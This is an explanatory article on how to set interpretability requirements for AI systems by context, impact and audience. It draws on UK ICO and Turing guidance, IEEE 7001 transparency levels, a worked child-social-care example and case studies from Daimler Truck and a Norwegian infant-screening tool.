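# How much explanation an AI system needs: setting interpretability requirements by context, impact and domain

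## What an interpretability requirement is and why it varies from project to project

Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how and why an artificial intelligence (AI) model produces its outputs. How much people need depends on the system and its use. Someone browsing a film service can ignore the reasons behind a suggestion and pick another film, but an official who relies on software to sort visa applications may have to defend the result to an applicant, a manager or a court. An interpretability requirement specifies, for a given project, what must be explainable, to whom and in what detail.

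Many writers use "explainability" to mean interpretability. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues, 2020) treats the two words as synonyms and notes that data scientists prefer "interpretability" while most policy documents use "explainability". Some practitioners use "interpretability" for an expert's grasp of the whole model and "explainability" for an end user's grasp of one decision. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), Zachary Lipton complained that researchers used "interpretability" in a quasi-mathematical way although it had no agreed meaning. A project team can avoid this problem by writing down who has to understand what, which an interpretability requirement should state anyway.

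### A model that people can read and one that they cannot

Suppose a licensing agency wants to forecast how many days an application will take. The simplest useful model is a linear equation, y = a + bx + ε, where y is the number of days, x is the number of missing documents and ε is the part the equation doesn't predict. If the estimates from the data are a = 10 and b = 4, a complete application takes about ten days and each missing document adds four, so anyone who can read the coefficient b can understand how missing documents affect the forecast.

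*Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety* (Leslie, 2019), the Alan Turing Institute's guide for public-sector teams, uses this one-variable equation as an example of a completely interpretable model. A change in x always has the same effect (linearity). The effect always runs in the same direction (monotonicity), so an application with more gaps can never get a shorter forecast. The model also has few enough parts for a reader to keep them all in mind. Leslie imagines the same equation with ten thousand variables. It would still be linear, but nobody could follow it. A model simple enough to read directly, such as a small equation, a short rule list or a scoring table, is intrinsically interpretable.

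Suppose the agency replaces the equation with a neural network, a model that passes its inputs through layers of small calculations whose settings, or parameters, it has learned from past cases. The network might take in two hundred facts about each application and forecast more accurately. Leslie points out that even a network with a hundred million parameters is a closed system of fixed operations. An engineer could list every operation, but the list would not show what role each part plays in producing a forecast. For that reason people call the network a black-box model. Mittelstadt, in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, also applies the term to models whose workings the observer cannot access, however simple they may be.

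The agency can still get an explanation by running a separate method on the trained network, an approach called post hoc explanation. One widely used method is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations). Suppose the network has forecast 31 days for an applicant. LIME generates many slightly altered copies of her application and collects the network's forecast for each. It then fits a small linear model g to these forecasts, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. The fit keeps the sum Σ wᵢ(f(zᵢ) − g(zᵢ))² small, where f is the network, zᵢ are the altered copies and wᵢ are their weights. The agency might then tell the applicant that, for applications like hers, each missing document adds about six days.

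Both models have now yielded a coefficient. The four-day figure comes directly from the equation, but the six-day figure comes from a second model that imitates the network in one small region and may imitate it poorly. How accurately an explanation reflects what the model computed is usually called faithfulness. Leslie warns that a small change in what counts as "close" to the original case can produce a very different explanation. Mittelstadt prefers to treat such imitations as tools from which people can derive explanatory statements, rather than as explanations themselves.

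The figure of six days is also a local explanation because it accounts for only one output. For another applicant, a missing document might make no difference. A global explanation accounts for how the model behaves overall. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, suggest that global explanations matter when the aim is scientific understanding or bias detection, and local ones when somebody needs a specific decision justified, such as a loan rejection. One sentence explains the linear equation both locally and globally, but the network needs a separate explanation for each, and the global one is much harder to produce. Mittelstadt notes that a person can understand a whole model only if it is relatively simple, whereas a local explanation may need to name only one influential factor. The requirement "the system must be explainable" therefore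 leaves most of the work undecided, because it doesn't specify which kind of explanation is needed.

Interpretability also differs from transparency as Mittelstadt uses the terms. For him, transparency concerns how people designed, tested and govern a system. The licensing agency could publish the origin of its training data, its test results and the name of the responsible official, and still be unable to tell the applicant why her forecast was 31 days. It could also give her the linear equation but have no record of who chose it or whether anyone checked it. Leslie, by contrast, makes transparency the umbrella term and divides it into process transparency and outcome transparency, with interpretability under the latter. Beaudouin and colleagues caution that information can be available without being comprehensible, as the network's source code would be to most applicants.

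### Leslie's first guideline

The Turing Institute published Leslie's guide with two government bodies, the Office for Artificial Intelligence and the Government Digital Service. *AI Ethics and Governance in Practice* (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2023) describes it as the UK government's official public-sector guidance on AI ethics and safety. The guide's first guideline on interpretability is to "look first to context, potential impact, and domain-specific need". Leslie breaks this into three factors: the type of application, the specificity of the domain, and the existing technology.

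Under type of application, a team considers what kind of tool it is building and where people will use it. Leslie compares two random forests, one that triages applicants at a licensing agency and one that triages sick patients in an emergency department. A random forest combines the answers of many decision trees, each a branching series of questions, and Leslie counts it as a black box. Both systems use the same technique and are equally opaque, so any difference in how much explanation they need must come from the setting.

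He calls the difference clear without spelling it out, but it can be inferred from the consequences of a mistake. If the agency wrongly sends an applicant to the back of the queue, she loses time, and staff can correct the mistake when she complains. The agency may need only enough explanation to answer that complaint. A patient whom the hospital wrongly ranks last may deteriorate before anyone notices. A nurse who has minutes to accept or override the ranking needs a reason she can check against the patient in front of her, and the hospital needs some assurance that the model will work on cases unlike those it was trained on.

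As a rough test, Leslie suggests that systems are likely to need less investment in interpretability if they are not safety-critical, do not directly affect people's lives and do not process potentially sensitive social and demographic data. The licensing tool does not clearly meet these conditions, since a taxi driver's income depends on getting the licence and the application form may well ask for age or nationality. His two cases therefore differ in degree, and he gives no scale for measuring the difference.

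The second factor, domain specificity, concerns what a profession, sector or regulator already expects a decision-maker to explain. Leslie asks teams to learn the sector's standards of explanation and justification, and what organisations and the public have come to expect from explanations in similar cases. These domain norms can affect which mathematical properties a model should have. In heavily regulated sectors, he writes, monotonicity is a highly desirable property. He gives the example of recruitment by examination. If candidate A scores higher than candidate B and the two are otherwise equal, the employer should not hire B and reject A. A monotonic model rules that outcome out. A more flexible model may not, and an employer who used one could have to defend a result that contradicts what people ordinarily expect of an exam.

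The remaining factor, existing technology, matters when a new system replaces an older algorithm. Leslie tells teams to assess how well the old system performed and how interpretable it was, and to use the result as a reference point for any trade-off. If an agency has used a scoring table for years, its staff can already tell applicants where they lost points. A neural network that forecasts slightly better would remove that ability, or require the agency to add post hoc methods to restore part of it. Leslie's comparison is with an earlier algorithm, but many public bodies are replacing a caseworker's judgement. In those cases, the baseline has to come from the domain norm, meaning the reasons caseworkers used to give.

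Leslie names potential impact in the guideline but considers it through the type of application rather than as a separate factor. He also gives no rule for cases in which the factors conflict, such as a low-stakes tool in a profession that customarily gives full reasons. He lists things to find out before choosing a model. Teams need the answers to apply his next two guidelines, which are to prefer standard interpretable techniques where possible and to weigh risks, supplementary tools and a plan for delivering explanations before adopting a black box.

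Later UK guidance has kept this approach. The Turing Institute expanded the guide into eight workbooks between 2021 and 2023, and the three factors recur in the checklist of *Build your system to ensure you are able to extract relevant information*, guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator. The UK government's *Data and AI Ethics Framework* (2025) is firmer than Leslie about the order of work. It says teams should assess how much explainability a project needs, given its domain and use, before they make technical or architectural decisions, partly to avoid investing in unsuitable technology. It gives social care and criminal justice as examples of contexts that might need a higher level. It also concedes that it may not be possible to explain fully why a large language model, the kind of model behind chatbots, produced a given output.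 A team can therefore set a requirement that its preferred technology cannot meet, and setting it early lets the team discover this before investing in that technology.

### When people can do without an explanation

Leslie's factors help a team find the need for explanation, but they are not a theory of where that need comes from. Doshi-Velez and Kim had proposed such a theory two years earlier. Besides accurate predictions, developers want qualities such as safety and fairness, which often cannot be reduced to a complete test. The problem developers specify for the machine is then only part of the problem they care about, a gap that Doshi-Velez and Kim call incompleteness. A good score on the specified part is weak evidence about the rest. An explanation lets a person examine the system's reasoning on the points that the test leaves out.

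They distinguish incompleteness from uncertainty. An estimate of a missile's position may be uncertain, but an engineer can quantify the uncertainty and reason about it formally. A form of discrimination that nobody has thought to look for is an example of incompleteness, because nobody can quantify it.

Their paper describes five situations in which such gaps arise. A scientist wants knowledge, which has no complete definition that a machine could optimise. Safety testers cannot list every scenario in which a complex system might fail. A lender wants fair decisions, but its idea of fairness is too abstract to encode fully. A clinical system may optimise a stand-in for the real goal, such as controlling cholesterol without considering whether patients will keep to the treatment. Designers may have to trade off two well-defined aims, such as privacy and prediction quality, without knowing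 exactly how one affects the other. On this account, the need for explanation can also shrink. Doshi-Velez and Kim observe that once researchers had formal definitions of privacy and fairness, they could study both rigorously without relying on interpretability.

The argument implies that people need no explanation in two cases. The first is when unacceptable results have no significant consequences. The second is when researchers have studied the problem so well, and validated the system so thoroughly in real use, that people trust it despite its imperfections. Doshi-Velez and Kim give ad servers, postal code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance as examples. Collision avoidance must fall under the second case, since a failure could kill everyone on board two aircraft. A system therefore needs explanation when its errors matter and testing has left something out, and high stakes alone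 do not create that need. A scheme that ranks systems only by possible harm would put collision avoidance near the top, though Doshi-Velez and Kim would ask for no explanation of it.

The exemptions are open to question. The paper sets no threshold for "sufficiently well-studied", so a confident developer could claim that exemption too early. Ad servers are a doubtful example of a harmless system, because one that showed well-paid jobs mainly to men would do real damage. More seriously, the argument treats explanation mainly as a way to check systems. Mittelstadt agrees that interpretability "is not a universal necessity", but he lists helping people exercise their legal rights among its uses. When a lender's thoroughly validated model turns someone down, the validation may satisfy the lender and its regulator, but it doesn't tell the decision subject, the person about whom the lender decides,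 what they could contest or change.

Incompleteness helps determine what kind of explanation to require. For self-driving cars, Doshi-Velez and Kim describe a range from general curiosity about how the cars make decisions, to checking a broad property such as safe urban driving, to checking a specific list of sensor inputs that would send a car off the road. Each calls for a different explanation. In *interpretability requirements*, guidance from the Assuring Autonomy International Programme at the University of York, Ward similarly distinguishes projects that must explain accidents afterwards for legal reasons from projects that cannot permit an accident, where predicting the model's behaviour may come first.

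### From expert systems to tiered duties

Beaudouin and colleagues recount that researchers were already trying to explain expert systems in the 1970s. These programs applied rules written by human specialists. Each rule was readable, but the rules became so numerous and interacted in such complicated ways that users could not follow the whole system. In 1993 Gerald Peterson wrote that people would not use neural networks in critical applications until they were convinced the networks were reliable, and that this required understanding their inner workings. Research revived around 2016. By then, deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, had produced results that its own practitioners needed tools to explain, the European Union had adopted its General Data Protection Regulation, and industrial users wanted explanations for safety-critical systems.

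Governments, companies and civil society groups then issued many statements of AI ethics, and transparency was among the most cited principles. A general principle applies in the same way to a film service and a hospital. Policymakers began to replace general principles with risk tiers, which group systems by possible harm and set different duties for each group. Beaudouin and colleagues expected in 2020 that impact assessments, structured estimates of the harm a system could do and to whom, would become mandatory for high-risk systems. The EU's AI Act later adopted risk tiers. Lecture slides from the University of Cambridge (2025) summarize its requirements as assessment and transparency for high-risk applications, and transparency for generative AI.

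### The order of the decision

A team starts by finding out who needs an explanation, what kind they need and how quickly, and turns the answers into written requirements. It then estimates the system's impact, for which Canada's federal government has a scored questionnaire, and checks whether the law attaches duties to the intended use, as European law does. Next it applies the norms of the domain, which are different in banking and insurance than in medicine or aviation. It chooses a model and a method only after it has set the level of explanation they must provide. Providers of general-purpose models cannot follow this order, because they build the model before anyone knows what a deployer, the organisation that puts it to use, will do with it. The order also assumes that higher stakes call for more explanation. Collision avoidance already puts that in doubt, and researchers have since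 tested the assumption on juries, in surveys and in experiments.

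## Identifying who needs an explanation, of what kind and how quickly

British organisations have had official guidance on this step since May 2020. The ICO and The Alan Turing Institute's *Explaining decisions made with AI* is for any organisation that uses AI to make or support decisions about individuals. It sets out six types of explanation and five contextual factors that help a team decide which types people will want. Leslie and Briggs (2021), in *Explaining Decisions Made With AI*, a workbook that condenses the guidance, summarise the types:

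- A rationale explanation gives the reasons that led to a decision, in accessible language.
- A responsibility explanation identifies who developed and manages the system, and whom to contact for a human review.
- A data explanation covers what data went into the decision and how the organisation used it.
- A fairness explanation covers the steps taken against bias, and whether this person received equitable treatment.
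- A safety and performance explanation covers what the organisation did to make the system accurate, reliable, secure and robust.
- An impact explanation covers how the organisation considered the system's effects on the person and on society, and what the decision means for that person.

Each type of explanation has a process-based part, which shows that the organisation followed good practice, and most also have an outcome-based part, which explains one person's result. For example, an employer giving a fairness explanation might describe how it tested its data for bias, and might also tell a rejected applicant whether someone with the same record but a different ethnicity would have got an interview.

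Some types of explanation require a more interpretable model than others. To give a rationale, an organisation must be able to trace how the model turned inputs into an output. To explain safety and performance, it can report error rates and stress test results, which it could do for a black box as well as for a scoring table. People can therefore need more explanation without needing a more interpretable model, if they want evidence of testing or the name of someone who can reverse the decision.

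### How each factor changes the explanation

The ICO's *Select priority explanations by considering the domain, use case and impact* says that in most cases a team should begin with rationale and responsibility explanations. The team should then add other types to suit the domain and likely impact, and record its reasons. The ICO's *What are the contextual factors?* lists all five factors, which came from research with the public that included citizens' juries. The ICO suggests which types of explanation suit each factor.

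| Factor | What the team asks | Explanation types it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | In what sector and setting will people use the system? | Safety and performance where errors endanger people; fairness where bias is a known concern; a basic rationale and responsibility in low-stakes settings such as online shopping |
| Impact | How severely could the decision affect the person or society? | Fairness, safety and performance, and impact when the effect is serious |
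| Data | Are the data social or biological, and could the person change them? | Rationale for both; data and fairness for social data; impact, and safety and performance, for biological data |
| Urgency | How soon must someone act on the result? | Impact, and safety and performance |
| Audience | What does the recipient already know? | Rationale for people who know the subject; safety and performance for people with technical knowledge; responsibility for people with neither |

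Two of the ICO's examples involve serious decisions but call for different explanations. In one, a company uses a system to filter job applications. If past hiring favoured men from all-male schools, the system may have learned to do the same, so a rejected applicant needs a fairness explanation and perhaps a data explanation. In the other, a radiologist uses a system to look for cancer in scans. The system may fail on an image unlike those in its training data, so the patient needs evidence of testing and performance. The ICO adds that a fairness explanation might matter here too, but it would show that the system is accurate for different demographic groups.

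The amount of explanation needed also depends on context. The ICO notes that a system that sorts complaints for a luxury retailer needs much less explanation than one that triages patients in critical care. It links the scope and depth of an explanation mainly to impact, but offers no scale and says there is "no hard and fast rule".

Under the data factor, the ICO asks whether a person could change the facts that the model used. A customer refused a loan because of her spending can act on a rationale, but a patient who cannot alter the genes behind a suggested diagnosis may care more about what the result means and how reliable it is. The ICO's further assumption that people are less likely to disagree with an output based on biological data is doubtful, since patients do seek second opinions. A patient who wants one may need the rationale as much as the loan applicant does.

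For urgent decisions, the ICO favours assurance about safety and consequences over a detailed rationale. A patient whose doctors are about to operate because of a model's warning has little time to consider how the model weighed her blood results. She needs to know what happens next and whether the system is reliable. Stakes and urgency rise together in emergency medicine, so a patient may want less detail about the model's reasoning than a loan applicant would.

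This advice concerns the decision subject. A triage nurse is under the same time pressure, but she has to accept or override the ranking, and a good overall error rate does not tell her whether the system is wrong about this patient. The ICO covers her needs under its audience factor. Staff who use a model need enough detail to reason from the evidence and recognise the model's limits, while auditors need whatever their review requires. A team should therefore identify the audience before applying the urgency factor.

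The factors can also conflict. An emergency decision based on disputed social data calls for quick assurance because it is urgent, and for a rationale because the data is disputed. Leslie and Briggs suggest giving explanations in layers, starting with the priority types and making the rest available afterwards. This resolves many conflicts, because a person who had no use for a rationale during the emergency may well want one a week later.

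Some recent evidence suggests that people rank kinds of explanation rather than just wanting more detail. In *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026), a participatory study, 84% of participants rated human review of a decision as essential, compared with 68% for an explanation of the determining factors. But when participants set thresholds on a ten-point scale for five scenarios, explaining the factors averaged higher (8.56) than human review (8.24). The study supports asking about both, but it does not settle which matters more.

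### The guidance since the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025

The guidance from the ICO and The Alan Turing Institute has never been binding. Its second part, *Explaining AI in practice*, calls it good practice and states that it is not a statutory code. The ICO placed the guidance under review after the Data (Use and Access) Act, which changed UK data protection law, received Royal Assent on 19 June 2025.

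The Act's new rules on automated decisions took effect on 5 February 2026 (Leiu, 2026, *Automated decision-making*). The ICO (2026) then consulted on draft guidance about those rules until 29 May. Under the draft, organisations should avoid overly technical accounts of algorithms or code (Inside Privacy, 2026, *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*). The ICO also plans a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decision-making (Local Government Lawyer, *ICO sets out plans for statutory AI code of practice*). On 13 November 2026, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

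Teams can still use the six types and five factors as a method, but they should check the 2020 text's statements about legal duties against the new rules.

### Two explanations of the same event

Beaudouin and colleagues use four contextual factors: the recipient of the explanation, the operational context, the level of harm the system could cause, and the legal and regulatory framework. Recipient and harm correspond to the ICO's audience and impact. Operational context can include urgency, since they also say that a user who must decide quickly needs a simple, fast explanation. They don't list data as a separate factor, and the ICO doesn't list law, although it mentions sector standards under domain.

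The legal factor matters most to teams outside data protection. The ICO and Turing guidance concerns systems that process personal data, so it would not cover software that looks for cracks in railway track. A safety regulator might still want an explanation of that software before certifying it, and a team that used only the ICO's list could overlook this.

Beaudouin and colleagues use the example of a semi-autonomous car that does not slow for a passing cyclist to show how the explanation needed depends on who receives it. The driver needs to know that the car has not recognised the cyclist, so that she can intervene. A crash investigator needs a detailed record of the car's decision-making that shows why it did not slow. That record would overwhelm the driver, and the driver's warning would not give engineers enough information to debug the car. The possible harm is the same in both cases,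 so setting the level of explanation by harm alone would not account for the differences in what each person has to do and how long they have to do it.

Beaudouin and colleagues borrow three questions about individual decisions from earlier work by Doshi-Velez and others: which factors counted most, whether changing one of them would have changed the result, and why the system treated two apparently similar cases differently. A team can ask the people who will receive the explanations which of these questions they would want answered.

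The question about changing a factor calls for a counterfactual explanation, which identifies a small change that would have produced a different result. Beaudouin and colleagues point out that a loan applicant gains more from learning how a higher income would affect the decision than from learning what would happen if she lived in another country. A counterfactual about something she cannot change, such as "What would happen if I were male?", gives her nothing to act on but could reveal discrimination. In the ICO's terms, a counterfactual can provide a rationale or a fairness explanation, depending on which input the team varies.

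Having examined the context and the available techniques, they choose a level of explanation by weighing its benefits against seven kinds of cost.

### Setting a testable level for each audience

Neither set of factors gives a team a target that an outsider could test. IEEE 7001-2021, a standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, is an attempt to provide one. According to the IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*, the standard has graded levels of transparency for five audiences: users, the wider public, certifiers, accident investigators, and expert advisers in legal or administrative proceedings. IEEE (2022) applies the standard to software such as chatbots and medical diagnosis systems as well as to vehicles and robots.

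*IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) described the scheme while it was still a draft. Each level is a property that an assessor can find present or absent. The drafters set level 1 at what a well-designed system of the time would already provide and made the higher levels more demanding, sometimes beyond what existing techniques could do. *Mind The Gap* (Schor, Norval and colleagues, 2024), a study of how designers understand the standard, includes the levels for users.

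| Level | What the user has |
|---|---|
| 0 | Little or no transparency |
| 1 | Accessible information about how the system works in general, with scenarios |
| 2 | Interactive training material |
| 3 | A way to get a brief, immediate explanation of the system's latest activity |
| 4 | A way to get a brief, immediate explanation of the system's activity in a given situation |
| 5 | A continuous explanation of the system's behaviour, adapted to the user's needs and context |

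For robots, Winfield and colleagues describe level 3 as a "why did you just do that?" function and level 4 as a "what would you do if…?" function. The driver in the cyclist example would need something closer to level 5, because the warning has to reach her before she thinks to ask.

The levels for accident investigators are about records instead. In the draft's version for robots, level 1 is a device that records the robot's surroundings before and during an accident. Level 2 is a time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and movements. Level 3 puts the log into a standard format and adds high-level decisions, level 4 adds the reasons for those decisions, and level 5 adds tools for visualising the log. A system can score high for one audience and zero for another, so a team has to set a separate target for each audience.

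In a System Transparency Specification, a designer sets a transparency level for each audience and gives the reason for it. Winfield and colleagues imagine a maker of household robot vacuum cleaners that wants to sell to hospitals and care homes. The company visits healthcare facilities and talks to staff, managers and cleaning contractors. It then specifies levels 1 and 2 for users and for the public, level 3 for certifiers and accident investigators, and level 4 for lawyers and expert witnesses.

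The company also records why it stopped there. Users do not need levels 3 and 4, because the robot has only a few behaviours and signals them with lights and sounds. Investigators do not need levels 4 and 5, because the robot's behaviours are limited and it does not learn. Winfield and colleagues see value in justifying the levels a team rejects. If the company later fitted a navigation system that learned from experience, its engineers could see that the reason for stopping at level 3 no longer held. After writing the specification, the company carries out an ethical risk assessment and revises the design if it finds problems.

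Under the draft, a system complies if it reaches level 1 for a single audience. A buyer therefore learns very little from a supplier's claim that a product complies with the standard unless the supplier also gives the levels.

Designers have had doubts about the user levels. Schor and colleagues interviewed 22 of them and showed each one a single level, between 1 and 3, with a scenario from the standard about either video moderation or credit scoring. Four found the level appropriate, eleven accepted it only under certain conditions and seven rejected it. One engineer said he could not judge whether he had provided "accessible information" without knowing who the users were and what they needed to know. The sample is small, but his objection is a good one because the levels specify the form of an explanation but not its content. A team still needs something like the ICO's types to decide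 what the explanation should cover.

*A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) similarly criticizes the draft's medical diagnosis example for not covering whether the system indicates its confidence or can answer contrastive questions, such as why it suggested one disease instead of another. The scoresheet also drops the division by audience, on the ground that stakeholders are not clearly distinct. They do overlap, since a driver who survives a crash may become a witness, but a team can give that person both explanations at different times.

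### Source, Depth and Scope

A robot with a "why did you just do that?" button could draw its answer from the process that chose the action, or from a separate program that produces a plausible guess. The IEEE definition of transparency requires the information to be truthful, but the user may be unable to check that. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (Sheh and Monteath, 2026, a repost of a 2018 paper) offers three dimensions a team can use to specify which explanations it will accept.

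The Source of an explanation is where its information comes from. An explanation is Introspective if it comes from the same process that produced the decision and keeps its symbolic meaning. It is a Post-Hoc Rationalisation if it comes from another system or from observing the model from outside. An explanation read from the coefficient in the licensing agency's equation is Introspective, while LIME's estimate of six days per missing document is a Post-Hoc Rationalisation. Many explanations fall between the two. A printout of every weight in a neural network is technically Introspective, but Sheh and Monteath dismiss it as too hard to understand to be useful.

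Depth is how far back the explanation goes. An Attribute explanation covers how the model used the facts of the case, and a Model explanation also covers how training data and background knowledge produced the model. Sheh and Monteath divide Attribute explanations into Attribute Identity, which names the facts that mattered, and Attribute Use, which shows how they mattered. Suppose the car missed the cyclist at dusk. An Attribute Identity explanation might highlight the part of the camera image that the car relied on. An Attribute Use explanation might add that the shape was too faint to cross the car's threshold for a cyclist. A Model explanation might show that the training images included few cyclists in poor light, so the manufacturer would know where else to expect the same mistake.

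Justification and Teaching differ in scope. Justification concerns a particular decision or group of decisions, while Teaching helps a person understand the system beyond those decisions. This is close to the distinction between local and global explanations, but Teaching can use examples, such as showing a user other cases that the system treats as similar.

Sheh and Monteath appear to swap two labels when they discuss forensic and compliance uses, referring to a Scope of Model and a Depth of Justification or Teaching. By their definitions, a crash investigator needs an Introspective Source and a Depth of Model, with a Scope of Justification for the crash itself and of Teaching for what the car might do elsewhere.

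They are less strict about everyday users, accepting Post-Hoc Rationalisation for someone puzzled by a service robot and suggesting that an explanation the person is likely to accept may be better than a true one. This conflicts with the IEEE definition, and with the ICO and Turing principle that explanations should be truthful. It would also be dangerous for the driver, who acts on the car's explanations. A team would do better to allow Post-Hoc Rationalisation only where a wrong explanation could do little harm, and to tell users when an explanation is a rationalisation.

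The three dimensions, Source, Depth and Scope, exclude by design how an explanation is presented, and they do not cover who receives it or when. A complete requirement therefore also needs an audience, a type of explanation and a time limit.

### A worked requirement: the Smith family

Leslie and Briggs describe a fictional case in which an organisation responsible for children's social care in an English borough uses a model to identify children at risk. After a neighbour reports a concern about the Smiths' child, a care worker visits, interviews the family and the neighbour, consults the model and decides that the child should go into care. The parents ask how and why this decision was made.

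The model is a logistic regression. It multiplies each fact about the family by a coefficient and adds the results to a constant to get a score, L. It then converts the score into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᴸ). For the Smiths, L is 2.24 and p is 90.36%, well above the 50% threshold. Two past referrals to social services add 2.08 to the score, earlier contact with the service adds 1.33, and a parent's criminal record adds 0.41. The parents say the referrals came from a neighbour they had a dispute with and that the earlier contact was unnecessary. The criminal record comes from a political demonstration two decades ago.

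Social care calls for fairness and data explanations in particular, because the people affected already worry that such models repeat past discrimination and rely on poor records. It also has an existing norm for explanations, since the organisation's own specialists know how care workers explained these decisions before the model existed.

The impact on a family can be very large, so the system also needs explanations of its safety and performance and of its impact. The model's precision is 0.86, so about one in seven of the children it flags are not at risk by its own definition.

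The data are social and open to dispute, so the parents need a rationale. They also need a fairness explanation, because income alone can change the result. The Smiths have £11,953 a year, and by the model's coefficients an otherwise identical family with £23,200 would fall just below the threshold.

The care worker may have to act within hours, while the parents are asking afterwards and have time for a full account. They also need different kinds of explanation. The parents left education with GCSEs, the exams that English pupils take at about 16, and nothing in the workbook suggests that they know any statistics. The care worker knows the field but may not know the model, and a reviewer or court will want to examine both. A requirement based on these answers could read as follows.

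Within ten working days of a request from parents, the organisation must explain to them in plain language, in writing and in person, which facts raised or lowered the estimate and by how much, what the estimate would have been without each disputed fact, how the care worker used the estimate, and who will review the decision. Before any decision, the system must show the care worker the estimate, the model's error rates, the facts that contributed most, and any value that staff estimated because the record was missing. If a reviewer or court requests it, the organisation must also supply the origin and quality of the training data, the definition of risk, and error rates for different groups of families. The source of all three explanations is Introspective. Their depth is Attribute Use for parents and the care worker, and Model for the reviewer or court. Their scope is Justification, with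 Teaching added for the care worker during training and for the reviewer or court.

The workbook sets no deadline, so the ten days are only an illustration. The logistic regression can meet the parents' part of the requirement. Removing the two referrals lowers the estimate to 54%, and removing the criminal record as well lowers it to 44%, below the threshold. The parents can see from these figures which facts are worth contesting, although the figures do not establish that the child is safe at home.

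An explanation can be wrong even when the model is readable. The workbook's chart of the eight most important features for the Smiths ranks them by coefficient, which puts earlier contact (1.33) above referrals (1.04). But the Smiths had two referrals, which together contributed more than earlier contact. The chart also omits income, whose coefficient is tiny because it applies to each pound. A care worker who relied on the chart would give the parents the reasons in the wrong order and leave out income, which raises the hardest question about fairness.

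The reviewer's needs are harder to meet. The organisation's data come from separate databases and spreadsheets, staff collected them for no stated purpose, and the team filled gaps with averages. The model also counts a child as at risk if the service took the child into care within six months of a referral, so a high estimate means that the family resembles those whose children the service has removed before. People can already read the model, but to satisfy a reviewer the organisation would need better records and a definition of risk that does not depend on its past decisions.

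## How project teams have drawn up explanation requirements

The requirement for the Smith family was fairly easy to write because the workbook supplied the family's circumstances and the model's coefficients. A team with a real system has to get such information from people, some of whom have never used a similar system.

The ICO consulted 56 organisations about its guidance during the first year. All used personal data and AI to make decisions about customers, and they included small firms, public bodies and established technology companies. Hackston (2021), in *Reflecting on the first year of the ‘Explaining decisions made with AI’*, reported for the ICO that they found the guidance useful and clear about what an explainable system needs, but long. Some thought the detail suited larger organisations, and that those without the technical staff to build and support an AI system might need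 extra help. The ICO published its summaries as a separate document and promised to add case studies, which the organisations said they would value.

Hackston concluded that the guidance was having "a material impact" on the organisations consulted. She based this on their opinions of the guidance. She does not say how many of them were explaining their decisions, what stopped the others, or whether any customer understood a decision better as a result.

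Researchers in requirements engineering have since produced case studies. This branch of software engineering deals with finding out what a system must do (called elicitation), writing it down and checking the result.

### Eight engineers and researchers at Daimler Truck

Habiba, Mauser and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RE Practices for Explainability*, watched eight engineers and researchers at the truck maker write explanation requirements from start to finish. The requirements were for Active Side Guard Assist, a driver-assistance feature that the participants already knew and that is covered by a UN regulation on detecting bicycles in a vehicle's blind spot. They tried three established techniques at each of three steps, thinking aloud, and then discussed the results as a group.

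| Step | Technique | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | Interviews | People understood "explanation" differently and had no shared terms |
| Elicitation | Brainstorming | Other concerns crowded out explanation, and a few people dominated |
| Elicitation | Task analysis, which breaks work into steps | Participants could not tell which steps needed an explanation |
| Specification | Structured natural language | Requirements overlapped, varied in level of detail and were hard to test |
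| Specification | Use case diagrams, which map users to functions | The diagrams had little room for a concern that affects every function |
| Specification | Softgoal graphs, which map how quality goals help or hinder one another | The graphs were complex and demanded an early grasp of the whole system |
| Validation | Structured user feedback | Nobody could measure requirements that were so vague |
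| Validation | Walkthroughs | Requirements lacked detail, and some stakeholders were missing |
| Validation | Compliance checking | Legal terms were unclear, and transparency conflicted with confidentiality |

Because the participants had not agreed on what an explanation was or whom it was for, they wrote requirements that they could not test. When they came to check these requirements, they often discussed the wording instead of whether an explanation would help anyone understand the system or make a decision.

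Habiba and colleagues conclude that existing techniques give limited support for drawing up explanation requirements. They plan to develop a framework that adds to these techniques and to test it with the same practitioners. Their results are preliminary, and the techniques may not be the only reason the participants had difficulty. No driver, crash investigator or lawyer took part, so engineers had to guess what such people would want to know. The participants also did not try the techniques on another hard-to-measure quality, such as ease of use, where they might have had just as much difficulty.

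### Three clinicians and nine infants in Norway

The developers of a Norwegian medical tool had access to its users, but asking them what explanations they needed still failed. The tool estimates an infant's risk of cerebral palsy, a disorder of movement, from a three-minute video. Specialists can usually make a confident diagnosis only when a child is between one and two years old, and in Norway they work mainly in the largest hospitals.

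Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues followed the project for 18 months and reported on it in *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2026). An earlier version of the paper was titled *Clinicians don't know what explanations they need*. The development team consisted of a software developer, a data scientist, two specialists in explainable AI and a product owner. Three clinicians tested the tool on nine infants. The researchers held eight interviews with the developers, sat in on ten of their meetings and observed the clinicians for 73 hours.

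The developers began by asking the clinicians what explanations they would need to trust the tool. The clinicians could not say, even when shown mock-ups, and they found the exercise an interruption because they had real patients to think about. Laboratory tests of several candidate explanations would have cost too much. So the team gave the clinicians a prototype that showed only a risk score, and waited to hear what they would ask. To limit any effect on the infants' treatment, the team could show a score only after the clinicians had decided what to do next.

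The clinicians agreed with the first infant's score of 1% and asked for no explanation. The second infant also scored 1%, but the clinicians had noticed some slightly worrying signs. Hanne, a specialist in cerebral palsy, asked whether she could "see what the model has seen" in the video, to check whether its reasoning matched hers.

To work out how to answer her, the developers spent three days watching the clinicians at work. During one examination, a clinician saw signs of cerebral palsy in a video that her two colleagues did not see. She argued little and instead replayed a ten-second stretch, pointing at the screen, until they saw the signs too. The developers realised that their tool could support this practice, so they added a graph of the predicted risk in each five-second window.

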